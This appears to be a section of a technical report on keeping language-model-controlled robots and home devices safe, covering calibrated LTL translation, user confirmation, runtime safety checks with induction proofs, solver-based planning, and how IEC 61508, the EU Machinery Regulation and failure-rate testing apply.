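None of these systems can detect which of its translations are doubtful. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can, using variation between samples. It builds the formula one operator or fact at a time.

At each step, the system asks a language model ten times for the next piece. It discards malformed answers, merges synonyms, and counts how often each remaining answer appears. In a shortened example from the paper, the instruction is "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", and the system takes five samples. Two name the red box, one a red package, one a green bottle, and one is malformed. The system discards the malformed answer and counts "red package" as "red box", so the red box gets 75 percent of the remaining answers and the green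 bottle gets 25 percent.

The next question is how frequent an answer must be before the system takes it seriously. Raw frequencies don't settle this, because models often repeat a wrong answer confidently. The researchers therefore calibrate a threshold on 200 instructions whose correct formulas they know. For instruction $i$, they find the step at which the correct piece was least frequent and compute

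$$r_i = 1 - \min_k F(s_i(k))$$

where $F(s_i(k))$ is the frequency of the correct piece at step $k$. For a target of 95 percent, they sort the 200 scores and take the 191st smallest, $\bar q$. From then on, every answer with a frequency of at least $1 - \bar q$ survives.

If $\bar q$ is 0.7, the threshold is 30 percent, so only the red box meets it and the system adds the box to the formula. If $\bar q$ is 0.8, the threshold is 20 percent and both objects meet it. The system then queries a second language model in the same way and keeps only the answers that meet the threshold for both models. (The calibration takes the minimum over both models.) If more than one answer is left, the user chooses. If the right answer isn't among them, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

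The threshold works because a new instruction of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 200 old ones. The chance that its score is no larger than the 191st is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95 percent. In that case, the correct piece survives at every step. This gives the guarantee

$$P(\phi \equiv \xi) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\xi$ is the instruction, $\phi$ is the finished formula and $\alpha$ is the failure rate that the engineer is willing to accept.

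The guarantee assumes that new instructions come from the same source as the calibration set, that the sampling settings stay the same, and that users pick the right answer when they see it. It is also an average over instructions, so a 95 percent target allows one instruction in twenty to fail and isn't a safety requirement that every run must meet.

### How often it asked and how often it was right

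Sundarsingh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the main model and DeepSeek v3 as the second. They ran ten rounds, each with 200 delivery and transport instructions for calibration and 20 for testing.

| Target | Correct, both models | Formulas needing the user | Correct, GPT-4o alone | Formulas needing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
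| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The second model barely affects accuracy, but it eliminates most of the questions to the user. With GPT-4o alone, the system would interrupt the user with a question on about one instruction in three.

When the researchers removed the threshold and always took GPT-4o's most frequent answer, 87.4 percent of formulas were correct. Many of the mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the model wrote

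$$\mathbf{F}(\text{monument} \wedge \text{photo}) \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\text{monument}$$

instead of

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{monument} \wedge \text{photo} \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\text{monument})$$

The first formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. If the robot were anywhere else, its planner would report that the task is impossible, which is a harmless failure. Other mistakes produce formulas that the robot can carry out.

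### Why a single fixed output would break the method

ConformalNL2LTL needs its samples to vary. If the model always gave the same output, every answer would have a frequency of 100 percent and the system would never get a second candidate. Calibration would fail too. If the fixed output were right on 87 percent of the calibration instructions, then on the other 13 percent at least one correct piece would have a frequency of zero, making the score 1. The 191st smallest score would then also be 1, so the threshold would drop to zero and every possible answer would pass. The engineer would know that the model is wrong 13 percent of the time but couldn't tell which instructions it gets wrong.

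An engineer can still make the whole procedure repeatable. On a server with a deterministic mode, ten fixed seeds give ten different samples, and every replay gives the same ten. The information comes from the differences among the samples, which don't have to change between replays.

Agreement between samples is weaker evidence of a correct translation when the instructions are unfamiliar. The researchers calibrated the system on delivery tasks, then tested it without recalibrating on other tasks, such as relaying messages and answering people's questions. With a target of 95 percent, 79.5 percent of formulas were correct, and the system asked the user about 3.5 percent. Raising the target to 99 percent increased accuracy to 84.5 percent. In most of the failures, the right answer was missing from the remaining candidates of one or both models. Mehta found the same weakness in agents that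 take a consistent route to a wrong answer.

The guarantee also depends on whose reading counts as correct. One test instruction began "Avoid going to region 5 until you reach street 4" and then used the word "while" to add a delivery from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot may start the delivery at any time, or only after it has reached street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues treated the first reading as correct and counted the second as an error. They point out that if the person who labels the calibration set reads such sentences differently from the user, the translation may do worse than the target. A household that wants the 95 percent guarantee to apply to its own way of speaking has to label the calibration examples itself.

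### Reading the formula back

The speaker knows which reading is correct, so the obvious remedy is to show them the robot's reading. Quartey builds robots around this idea in the doctoral thesis *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (October 2026). The thesis's system, LIMP, turns an instruction into explicit constraints and an instruction-specific map, which people can inspect, and includes an interactive step for verifying the symbols.

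Few residents can read LTL, but fixed rules can translate a formula into plain English. For example, "**G** ¬stairs" becomes "the robot will never be on the stairs". As with ThingTalk's confirmation sentences, ordinary code has to generate the English from the formula itself.

Plain English can also bring back the ambiguity that the formula removed. Suppose a resident says, "Wash the mop, then clean the kitchen." Two candidate translations are

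$$\mathbf{F}(\text{wash} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{clean})$$

$$(\neg\text{clean} \;\mathbf{U}\; \text{wash}) \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{clean}$$

The first allows the robot to clean the kitchen with a dirty mop, wash the mop, and clean again, but the second doesn't. "The robot will wash the mop and then clean the kitchen" sounds like a fair summary of either, and the resident would approve both.

Asking "May the robot start on the kitchen before it has washed the mop?" would distinguish the two formulas. Software can find a run to ask about by searching for one that satisfies one formula and violates the other. The benchmark by English and colleagues stores one satisfying and one violating run with every formula, and they suggest using such examples as feedback for translation systems. Residents could judge the same examples without knowing logic.

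### What people say and what they want

Confirmation assumes that the speaker has a clear and complete intention to compare with the formula. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, studied how to help people work out that intention. They argue that everyday language is too vague, while step-by-step instructions are too specific. A nurse might tell a robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it will still go to the room before coming back to hand over the medication, because the instruction includes the room.

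Distill takes the user through five stages:

1. The user describes the task in ordinary words.
2. The user builds a list of steps from a menu of robot actions.
3. Software removes steps that later ones imply, such as walking to an object before grabbing it, and the user can put them back.
4. For each remaining step, the user decides whether the action itself matters or only its result.
5. The user marks which steps can happen in any order.

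The last stage determines whether order matters, which a translator into LTL otherwise has to guess. If it does, the formula is $\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{F}\,b)$ or the stricter version with "until"; otherwise it is $\mathbf{F}a \wedge \mathbf{F}b$. People often don't indicate which they mean. When participants chose their own tasks, only 23 percent used words such as "then" or "after".

The researchers recruited 61 people online. Half received a task with two known goals: a patient must have ibuprofen, and a doctor in intensive care must have an X-ray file. Among the 28 who gave usable data, the instructions achieved both goals in 21 cases, one goal in five and neither in two. Removing the redundant steps shortened the successful lists from an average of 9.5 steps to 4.5.

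These results came from the lists after the software had shortened them, and the numbers didn't change when the participants reviewed the lists. A quarter of the participants finished with instructions that missed at least one goal, although they had received both goals in writing. In the review, they were asked which steps were essential rather than whether the robot would achieve the goals. A better question might have caught more mistakes, and some people may have struggled with the menu. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat approval as proof that a translation is correct.

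### How far confirmation closes the gap

Confirmation works best on mistakes that are visible in the wording and matter to the speaker, such as the wrong room or a missing "never". It works less well when the English fits several formulas, though asking about specific runs can help in those cases. A resident who has to approve every trip to the kitchen will soon approve them without reading, so it makes sense to ask only when the samples disagree or the task is risky.

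The speaker may also approve a formula that states the request correctly but does not keep the robot safe. Quartey separates three questions: whether the robot understood the request, whether its actions have the intended effects, and whether its internal picture still matches reality. Approving "The robot will never be on the stairs" confirms only that the robot understood the request. If the map labels the front stairs but not the two steps down to the laundry room, the resident will approve the sentence and the planner will prove its plan correct, but the robot may still fall.

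A speaker also cannot confirm a condition that nobody thought to mention. Even the official test of a robot's success can fail to match the instruction. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) cites an analysis of one robot system's failed attempts. In about a quarter of them, the success condition was absent from the instruction or contradicted it.

For hazards that are the same every day, an engineer can avoid the translation problem. If the robot must never use the stairs, the engineer writes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{stairs}$ once, checks it carefully, and has the planner add it to whatever formula the language model produces:

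$$\phi_{\text{instruction}} \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{stairs}$$

A mistranslated instruction can then send the robot to the wrong room, but the planner won't accept a plan that uses a staircase on the map. If a resident asks for something upstairs, the planner reports that no plan exists. The rule against stairs holds however much the translations vary, because it doesn't come from the language model. It constrains only the plan, so the robot also needs a check that can block unsafe actions while it is moving, in case it slips or finds a staircase the map doesn't show.

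## Checking every command outside the model

A runtime check is a component outside the model that allows, changes or blocks each command based on the current state of the device. Unlike a grammar, which rules out the same commands at all times, it can allow "heater on" in a cold room and block it in a hot one.

Runtime checks are the strongest argument that safe control doesn't need determinism. If a check passes only commands that keep the device in a safe set of states, and a safe fallback is always available, the device stays safe whatever the model writes.

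### A proof that leaves out the model

Let $x_k$ be the state of the device at step $k$, $u_k$ the command it receives, and $w_k$ a disturbance, such as a draught or a slipping wheel, from a set $W$ that the engineer has specified. The next state is

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

The engineer chooses a set $S$ of states that all meet the safety requirement, and a fallback command $b$ that never leads out of it:

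$$x \in S \Rightarrow f(x, b, w) \in S \text{ for every } w \in W$$

The check passes the model's command $u$ only if $f(x, u, w)$ lies in $S$ for every $w$ in $W$. Otherwise it sends $b$.

The proof is by induction. The device starts in $S$. Suppose it is in $S$ at step $k$. If the check passes the command, the next state is in $S$, because that was the condition for passing it. If the check sends the fallback, the next state is in $S$ because the engineer chose $b$ to keep the device in $S$. The device is therefore in $S$ at every step.

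The proof does not depend on where $u$ came from, so it still holds if the model samples at any temperature, changes its answer with the server's load, or follows an attacker's instructions. This goes further than the two-lamp example, where every command the controller might send was harmless, because here some of the model's commands can be dangerous.

The set $S$ is usually smaller than the set of acceptable states. A robot moving at full speed towards a wall one centimetre away hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can stop it in time, so that state can't belong to $S$.

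### A heater with a limit of 24 °C

Suppose a bedroom must never get hotter than 24 °C, and nothing except the heater warms it. The engineer has measured three things:

- The room warms by at most 0.2 °C a minute.
- The temperature reading is up to two minutes old.
- After the heater switches off, its hot element warms the room by up to 0.3 °C more.

The check runs once a minute, and an "on" command lasts only until the next check. The safe set contains every state in which the room temperature, plus the warming still to come from the element, is at most 24 °C. The fallback, "off", keeps the room in this set because it adds no new heat.

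If the reading is $y$, the room may already be at $y + 0.4$. Another minute of heating could bring it to $y + 0.6$, and the element could then take it to $y + 0.9$. In general, with a heating rate $r$, a delay $d$, a time between checks $\Delta$ and leftover warming $c$, the check passes "on" only if

$$y + r(d + \Delta) + c \le 24$$

With these numbers, it passes "on" up to a reading of 23.1 °C.

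| Reading | Highest possible now | After another minute on | After the element cools | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.0 °C | 22.4 °C | 22.6 °C | 22.9 °C | Pass |
| 23.1 °C | 23.5 °C | 23.7 °C | 24.0 °C | Pass |
| 23.9 °C | 24.3 °C | 24.5 °C | 24.8 °C | Block |

A simpler check that compared the reading with 24 °C would pass the command in the last row, and the room could reach 24.8 °C.

The room will now stay within the limit even if the model writes "on" every minute for a week or chooses at random. The same is true if the model stops responding, because each "on" expires after a minute.

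### Reachability analysis for a moving robot

A heater has one temperature to track, but a robot can move in many ways, and its engineer may not have an exact formula for $f$. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) estimates the robot's behaviour from recorded data. Reachability analysis then computes a region that contains every state the robot could reach under a given plan.

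They first drove the robot around an empty space and recorded 600 steps, each with the robot's position and direction, the speed and turning rate it received, and where it ended up. In use, the system repeats the following cycle:

1. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, the distance to the goal and readings from a laser distance sensor. It writes a plan of three steps, each with a speed and a turning rate.
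2. Software computes the region that the robot could reach after each step.
3. If any region overlaps an obstacle, the software calculates how small changes to the speeds and turning rates would affect the overlap, adjusts the plan accordingly and checks it again.
4. If it can't find a safe plan in time, the robot goes back to its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.
5. The robot carries out the first step only, and the cycle starts again.

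For the second stage, the software fits a simple linear model $M_j$ to the recorded data near the planned action $u_j$. In shortened notation, the region grows from one step to the next as

$$\hat R_{j+1} = M_j(\hat R_j, u_j) + W + Z_L + Z_\epsilon$$

Here $W$ covers random noise, $Z_L$ covers the largest mismatch between the linear model and the data, and $Z_\epsilon$ covers behaviour in the gaps between data points. Adding two regions means adding every point of one to every point of the other.

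In a one-dimensional version, suppose a robot stands 1 m from a wall and plans three one-second steps at 0.3 m/s. If its real speed can differ from the plan by up to 0.05 m/s, it travels 0.25 to 0.35 m after one step, 0.5 to 0.7 m after two, and 0.75 to 1.05 m after three. The last range includes the wall, so the plan fails the check, although the expected distance is 0.9 m. Slowing the third step to 0.2 m/s changes the last range to 0.65 to 0.95 m, which passes if the robot can then stop within 5 cm.

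The safety proof is the same induction as for the heater, with the previous safe plan as the fallback. Hafez and colleagues report no collisions in tests with a small wheeled robot in two simulated settings (block-shaped obstacles and a furnished house) and with a real model car in a laboratory. A filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep the robot 0.5 m from obstacles and still allowed some collisions, while theirs worked at 0.1 m.

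The check took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. GPT-4o could supply at most 1.5 plans a second. The prompt required a speed of at least 0.1 m/s, because otherwise the model sometimes wrote zero. The safety layer could still set the speed to zero, so the robot's ability to stop never depended on the model.

The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot senses them immediately, that the noise stays within its bounds and that the 600 recorded steps represent the robot's behaviour well enough. It also doesn't cover whether the robot reaches its destination. The researchers found that GPT-4o failed to plan at all with some wordings of the prompt.

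### Letting a solver build the plan

A check can reject so many commands that little gets done. In another design, the model describes what the user wants and ordinary software builds a plan that meets the rules. *SafeRun* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for running workouts, where too much hard training causes injuries.

The model turns a request into settings such as the number of weeks, the weekly distance and the day of a hard session. A constraint solver then fills in the schedule by searching for values that satisfy a list of rules. The rules limit the number of hard sessions and the total distance each week, and keep hard sessions off consecutive days. No run may exceed half the week's distance, and hard running may not exceed a tenth of it.

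The researchers compared SafeRun with two alternatives on 400 combinations of a request and a runner. In one, the model received the rules in its prompt and wrote the schedule itself. In the other, it wrote and ran its own planning code. The safety columns give the percentage of schedules that met every rule. The last column gives another language model's score, from 0 to 100, for how well SafeRun's schedules followed the request.

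| Model | Safety, rules in prompt | Safety, own code | Safety, SafeRun | Instructions, SafeRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5 | 96.0 | 100 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8 | 96.2 | 100 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.5 | 96.5 | 100 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 82.1 |

(The paper's text describes SafeRun's instruction scores as rising from 82.1 to 87.3, a range that leaves out three of the five models.)

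The perfect safety scores are expected from this design, because the test applied the kind of rules that the solver enforces. They show that the software worked on these requests, all of which had a safe solution. GPT-5 with the rules in its prompt broke a rule in only about one in 400 schedules, so the solver adds little to a strong model's measured score. The solver's advantage is that it also enforces the rules on requests nobody tested.

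Enforcing safety didn't make SafeRun worse at following instructions on average. Its mean instruction score was 81.5, compared with 69.2 for putting the rules in the prompt and 80.3 for the model's own code. In one example, a runner asked for 50 km a week in five runs, one of them hard. The prompted model scheduled 35 km in four runs, and its 5 km hard session was over a tenth of the total. SafeRun scheduled the full 50 km, and its hard session was exactly a tenth of the total.

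The solver adds random variation so that schedules don't become repetitive, despite the promise of determinism in the paper's subtitle. In the same example, the runner rests on Tuesday and Saturday in the first week and on Thursday and Saturday in the second. Both weeks are safe because the solver applies the rules to every schedule it produces.

### Issuing commands or tuning a controller

SafeRun's model never writes the schedule itself. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, recommend a similar division of labour for physical devices. The model adjusts the settings of a certified controller, meaning one whose behaviour engineers have already proved, and the controller sends the commands:

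$$u(t) = \kappa(x(t); \theta(t_k))$$

The controller $\kappa$ responds continuously to the state $x(t)$. The settings $\theta$ come from the model's most recent successful answer, at time $t_k$. In the bedroom, the model would choose a target such as 21 °C every few minutes or hours, and a thermostat would switch the heater on and off.

| | Model issues commands | Model tunes a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
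| Typical output | "Heater on" | Target of 21 °C |
| Model answers late or not at all | Check must switch the heater off | Thermostat keeps the last target |
| Worst effect of a wrong output | Depends on the check | Room too warm or cool, within the permitted range |
| What engineers must prove | Every passed command is safe in the current state | Thermostat is safe for every permitted target and every change between targets |
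| What the resident can ask for | Anything the device can do | Only what the settings cover |

Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model controls the motors more directly. In their classification, guarantees are strongest for models that write code for engineers to verify before use, followed by models that tune a controller. Models that issue commands directly have weak guarantees unless a separate filter intervenes.

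One such filter changes a command as little as possible instead of blocking it. It uses a control barrier function $h$, which is zero or positive in the safe set, and picks the command closest to the model's that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

For a heater with adjustable power, $h$ could be $24 - T$, where $T$ is the room temperature in °C, and $\alpha$ could be 0.1 per minute. If we ignore the sensor delay and the hot element, the room may warm by at most $0.1(24 - T)$ degrees a minute. A heater that can warm the room by 0.2 °C a minute may run at full power up to 22 °C, at half power at 23 °C and not at all at 24 °C.

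Tuning has its own gap, listed in the table as "every change between targets". A heat pump may be safe at any fixed target but wear out if the model alternates between 16 and 24 °C every minute. Du and Chan report that researchers have hardly analysed the effects of such switching. Their own stability argument assumes a limit on the size of the model's errors, which nobody can yet establish in general, so they call it a design template rather than a theorem. The safe-set proof needs no such limit, because the check restricts which commands reach the device, however large the model's errors are.

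### A validator for a home without the cloud

In *Speaking to the Edge*, Hewitt (2026) describes building a home assistant that runs entirely on local hardware, with a "gatekeeper" between the model and the devices. The gatekeeper is a short program with a file that lists every device, its attributes and the values each attribute may take. It blocks any part of the model's output that doesn't match the file.

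In the test, a loudspeaker played 390 recorded commands to the assistant, which transcribed them and passed the text to a version of the Qwen2.5 model.

| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in which the gatekeeper blocked something | 7.69% | 9.23% |
| Commands with a correct final result | 80.77% | 82.05% |
| Average response time | 1.98 s | 2.71 s |

The larger model was slightly more accurate, but its commands had to be blocked slightly more often. In a separate test of the larger model, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 changed the share of correct updates by only about one percentage point. A household would gain far more from fixing incorrect commands than from making the model less random.

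Hewitt classified 35 of the blocked errors. Only five were values outside a permitted range, such as air conditioning at 95 °C. Sixteen were options the device lacks, such as locking a window that can only open and close, twelve were invented attributes, and two were invented devices. Many of these commands would probably have had no physical effect. Blocking them still matters, because otherwise the assistant's record of the home would list the window as locked. The resident could still be misled, because the model's spoken explanation doesn't go through the gatekeeper.

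The gatekeeper doesn't enforce a safe set as the proof defines it. The 35 °C heating limit in its file reflects what the device accepts rather than what is safe for a sleeping person. It also checks each value separately, with no rules about combinations of values or the state of the home. When a user asked the assistant to guard the home, the model locked the front door but set the garage door to "unlocked", and the file allows both values.

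Blocking only part of an output can create a new danger. Suppose the model responds to a delivery with commands to unlock the door and turn on a camera, but gets the camera's name wrong. The gatekeeper would block the camera command and let the unlock command through. A safer rule would block both commands. Hewitt proposes rules on combinations as future work, such as keeping the security system on at night.

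### Hazards that nobody listed

The proof covers only the hazards that the safe set excludes. The 24 °C limit does not prevent a blanket on the heater from catching fire, because that can happen while the room is still cool.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that tries to find such hazards before a robot starts. A language model checks each request for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that remain after the task, such as an object left where someone could trip. It assesses the task alone, then the surroundings, then the person. Software matches each hazard to a human-written template that contains the conditions for preventing it.

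Fixed rules then decide. They reject the request if a severe hazard is unpreventable. If important information is missing or a hazard has no template, they refer the request to the user. Otherwise they authorise it and combine the templates into a contract with three kinds of condition. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the contract might contain:

- an invariant, which must always hold: the cup stays upright;
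- a guard, which must hold before a particular action: the robot lets go only when someone has a grip on the cup;
- an abort condition, which stops everything: a small child comes within half a metre.

Software works through the robot's plan step by step and uses Z3, a solver for logical conditions, to check it against the contract. A monitor repeats the checks while the robot moves. If it finds a violation, it halts the robot and rejects all further commands.

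On a benchmark of 230 requests, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe ones and 77 of the 83 safe ones. Two systems that relied on constraints alone, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe requests. GPT-4o with a suitable prompt also authorised none of the unsafe requests, but it authorised only 43 of the safe ones. This benchmark tested the decision made before the robot starts. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts and the monitor on a real robot, but they give only qualitative results.

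SafeGate was worse than GPT-4o alone at recognising ambiguity. It asked the user about 28 percent of the requests that the researchers labelled ambiguous, while GPT-4o alone asked about 91 percent.

The fixed rules are deterministic, but their input comes from a language model. If the model overlooks a hazard, the contract contains no condition against it, and the rules may authorise the request. The results on unsafe requests are therefore measurements, not proven guarantees like the heater's limit. An engineer can apply some conditions to every request, as with the fixed rule against stairs, and let the model add others but not remove any.

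### Wrong readings and late commands

The heater's check relies on its thermometer. If the reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 °C, the engineer lowers the threshold from 23.1 to 22.6 °C and the proof still holds. But if the sensor sticks at 20 °C, its error has no limit and the check will pass "on" indefinitely. The check could block further heating when the reading hasn't changed after ten minutes with the heater on, or use the higher of the readings from two sensors. A mechanical cut-off inside the heater would work even if both sensors failed.

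In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) let a mobile robot move forward only if its laser sensor shows enough free space for the whole distance plus a margin, in every direction within a certain angle of its heading. They point out that an attacker could corrupt the sensor's readings with a reflective surface. The rule treats turning as safe, which may be true of a round robot but not of one that carries a long pole.

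Cameras can detect hazards that a thermometer or distance sensor misses, but software often misjudges the images. In their survey of programs for the physical world, Li and colleagues cite a test of thirteen detectors that judge from images whether a robot arm has completed its task. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. A proof that assumes correct readings doesn't apply to a check built on such a detector.

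Delay reduces what a safe device can do. If the temperature reading travels through a cloud service and can be ten minutes old, the heater's threshold falls from 23.1 to 21.5 °C. If the delay has no upper limit, no threshold is safe, so the check has to switch the heater off whenever a recent reading is missing.

Commands can also arrive late. Suppose the check approves "unlock" while the resident is at the door, but a network fault delays the command for ten minutes and the resident leaves in the meantime. The door then unlocks with the resident gone, even though the approval was correct when it was given. To prevent this, the lock should discard old commands, or the check should run on the lock itself.

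### When stopping isn't safe

Switching the heater off is a safe fallback only while a cold room is harmless. If a frail person sleeps there, the room might have to stay between 16 and 24 °C, and switching the heater off on a winter night would eventually violate that requirement. The fallback then has to be a thermostat. Even a thermostat fails if the room loses heat faster than the heater can supply it, and no check on the model's commands can fix that.

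Stopping is safe for the robots in the study by Hafez and colleagues because the obstacles don't move. In a busy corridor, someone can trip over a stopped robot. SafeGate's permanent halt can also be unsafe if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

A door lock may have no safe state, because a locked door can trap people in a fire and an unlocked one can let in a burglar. The engineer can create a fallback by changing the device, for example by using a lock that always opens by hand from the inside. Locking is then a much safer fallback, although it can still shut a resident out.

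### Safe commands that nobody wanted

A runtime check can't detect whether the model understood the request. If the resident asks for 21 °C and the model sets 17 °C, the command is safe but isn't what the resident asked for.

Such a mistake affects only comfort when a heater is within its limits, but the safety of a command to a lock depends on what the resident intended. "Unlock" is right if the resident asked for it and dangerous if the resident said "lock", and the door may be in the same state in both cases. A door sensor can't distinguish them, so the check needs information from the resident, such as confirmation on a phone.

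### Does the check itself have to be deterministic?

The proof relies on one property of the check. If the check passes a command, the next state must be in the safe set:

$$\text{pass}(x, u) \Rightarrow f(x, u, w) \in S \text{ for every } w \in W$$

The check doesn't have to allow every safe command, and it may block some unpredictably. If the heater's check randomly blocked one in ten safe "on" commands, the room would warm more slowly but would never exceed 24 °C. The simpler check that compares the reading with 24 °C is deterministic but can let the room reach 24.8 °C.

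The robot system of Hafez and colleagues can vary in this harmless way. Its software has a limited time to repair an unsafe plan. It may find a repair on an idle computer but run out of time on a busy one and return to the previous plan. The robot's route may therefore differ, but both routes are safe.

Zhang and colleagues still chose a deterministic rule for their robot, partly because they wanted its decisions to be fast and easy to explain.

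Wrongly blocking a command is harmless only if the fallback is safe. Wrongly blocking a heater's "on" command leaves a healthy adult slightly cold. But if a door has no manual release and the hall fills with smoke, wrongly blocking "unlock" is as dangerous as wrongly allowing it at three in the morning. An engineer who can't change such a lock has to find out how often the check makes each kind of error.

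## Failure-rate targets and what repeated tests can show

Before approving a controller, a certifier needs a limit on how often it may fail dangerously and evidence that it stays within that limit. The best-known source of such limits is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and electronic systems that people rely on for safety. In the European Union, some machines must also comply with the Machinery Regulation. Neither text requires a controller to give identical output for identical input.

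### What IEC 61508 asks of hardware and software

Hardware parts wear out at unpredictable times, so IEC 61508 limits how often they may fail dangerously. It groups the limits into safety integrity levels, or SILs. *IEC 62061*, a page by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives a related machinery standard's hourly limits for three levels.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
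|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

IEC 61508 adds a fourth, stricter level. The standard's targets go no lower than about 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour (IEC, 1998). For a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency cut-off, the targets are set in failures per demand instead and go no lower than about 10⁻⁵.

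The ILO Encyclopaedia distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic faults, which are mistakes in the specification or design that cause a failure under certain conditions, such as a particular combination of inputs. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are systematic, and IEC 61508 therefore regulates how people develop it. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a page from the British standards body BSI on the standard's draft third edition, describes measures and techniques that developers must apply from design to later modification, graded by how much depends on the software.

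An annex to the software part, which is guidance rather than a requirement, lists properties that these techniques should produce, including predictability of behaviour. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, describes the properties as goals that may conflict. It also quotes the annex's three levels of rigour for evidence. The lowest level includes field trials and testing based on judgement, the middle level needs objective criteria such as measured test coverage, and the highest needs systematic reasoning such as a formal proof. The annex recommends at least the lowest level for SIL 1 and 2, the middle level for SIL 3 where available, and the highest available level for SIL 4. The induction proof for the heater's 24 °C limit is evidence of the highest level if the engineer's measurements are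 right.

"Predictable" also has a narrower meaning in this field. In a report on object-oriented programming, IEC (2025) uses it to describe timing and the use of resources such as memory. This meaning is closer to arc42's temporal determinism than to producing identical text.

*Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* criticises the standard's software part for not requiring developers to demonstrate any property of the finished system. It proposes requiring them to write a rigorous specification of what the software must do and check it for consistency and completeness. If the criticism is right, a developer could apply every technique the standard recommends without measuring how often the controller unlocks the wrong door.

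An assessor could still decide that a language model is too unpredictable for a safety function if it samples its answers. But the same objection applies to a greedy model, because nobody can predict how it will respond to a phrase it hasn't received before.

The third edition will cover artificial intelligence explicitly. According to BSI, the draft sorts AI software into three technology classes. The general part applies to the first class, and to the second only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For the third class, the general part covers only the hardware that runs the software. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the new edition in early 2027.

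### What the Machinery Regulation asks of machine learning

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (Regulation 2023/1230) is binding law. It lists six higher-risk categories that an independent body must assess, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* delayed the date the regulation applies by six days, to 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a certifier's guide, notes that manufacturers will have no transition period in which to choose between the old and new rules.

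The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that "self-evolving" describes a language model even if its weights stay fixed after installation, because the model's behaviour evolved during training and appears when the model runs. On this reading, a fixed model on a deterministic server needs the same independent assessment as one that samples. This is one company's interpretation, and a regulator or court might read the word more narrowly.

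The regulation's Annex III also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. This requirement applies to every run, and a robot can meet it while taking a different route each time.

Most of the home examples fall outside this law, which excludes household appliances for domestic use where the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover them (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*). The law would normally apply to a warehouse robot. If a language model plans that robot's route and ordinary code stops the robot when people are near, the code is the safety component, and it contains no machine learning. Manufacturers will probably prefer this arrangement, because a short program is much easier to certify than a language model.

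### Where the figure of 3,000 trials comes from

Suppose a controller fails on a share $p$ of requests. The chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, an engineer needs enough trials that a controller with exactly that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

$$(1 - 0.001)^n \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

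Because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ trials with no failures. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials, or about 4,740 if one fails. The 95 percent means that a controller with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would rarely pass, not that a controller that passes is 95 percent likely to be good enough.

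The trials have to represent the requests that residents will make. If $w(x)$ is the share of requests that are $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability that the controller fails on $x$, then

$$p = \sum_x w(x)\, q(x)$$

Every $q(x)$ is either 0 or 1 for a deterministic controller, but it can also lie in between for one that samples. If the engineer draws each test request at random from real use and runs it once, each trial fails with probability $p$ for either kind of controller, so both need the same 3,000 trials.

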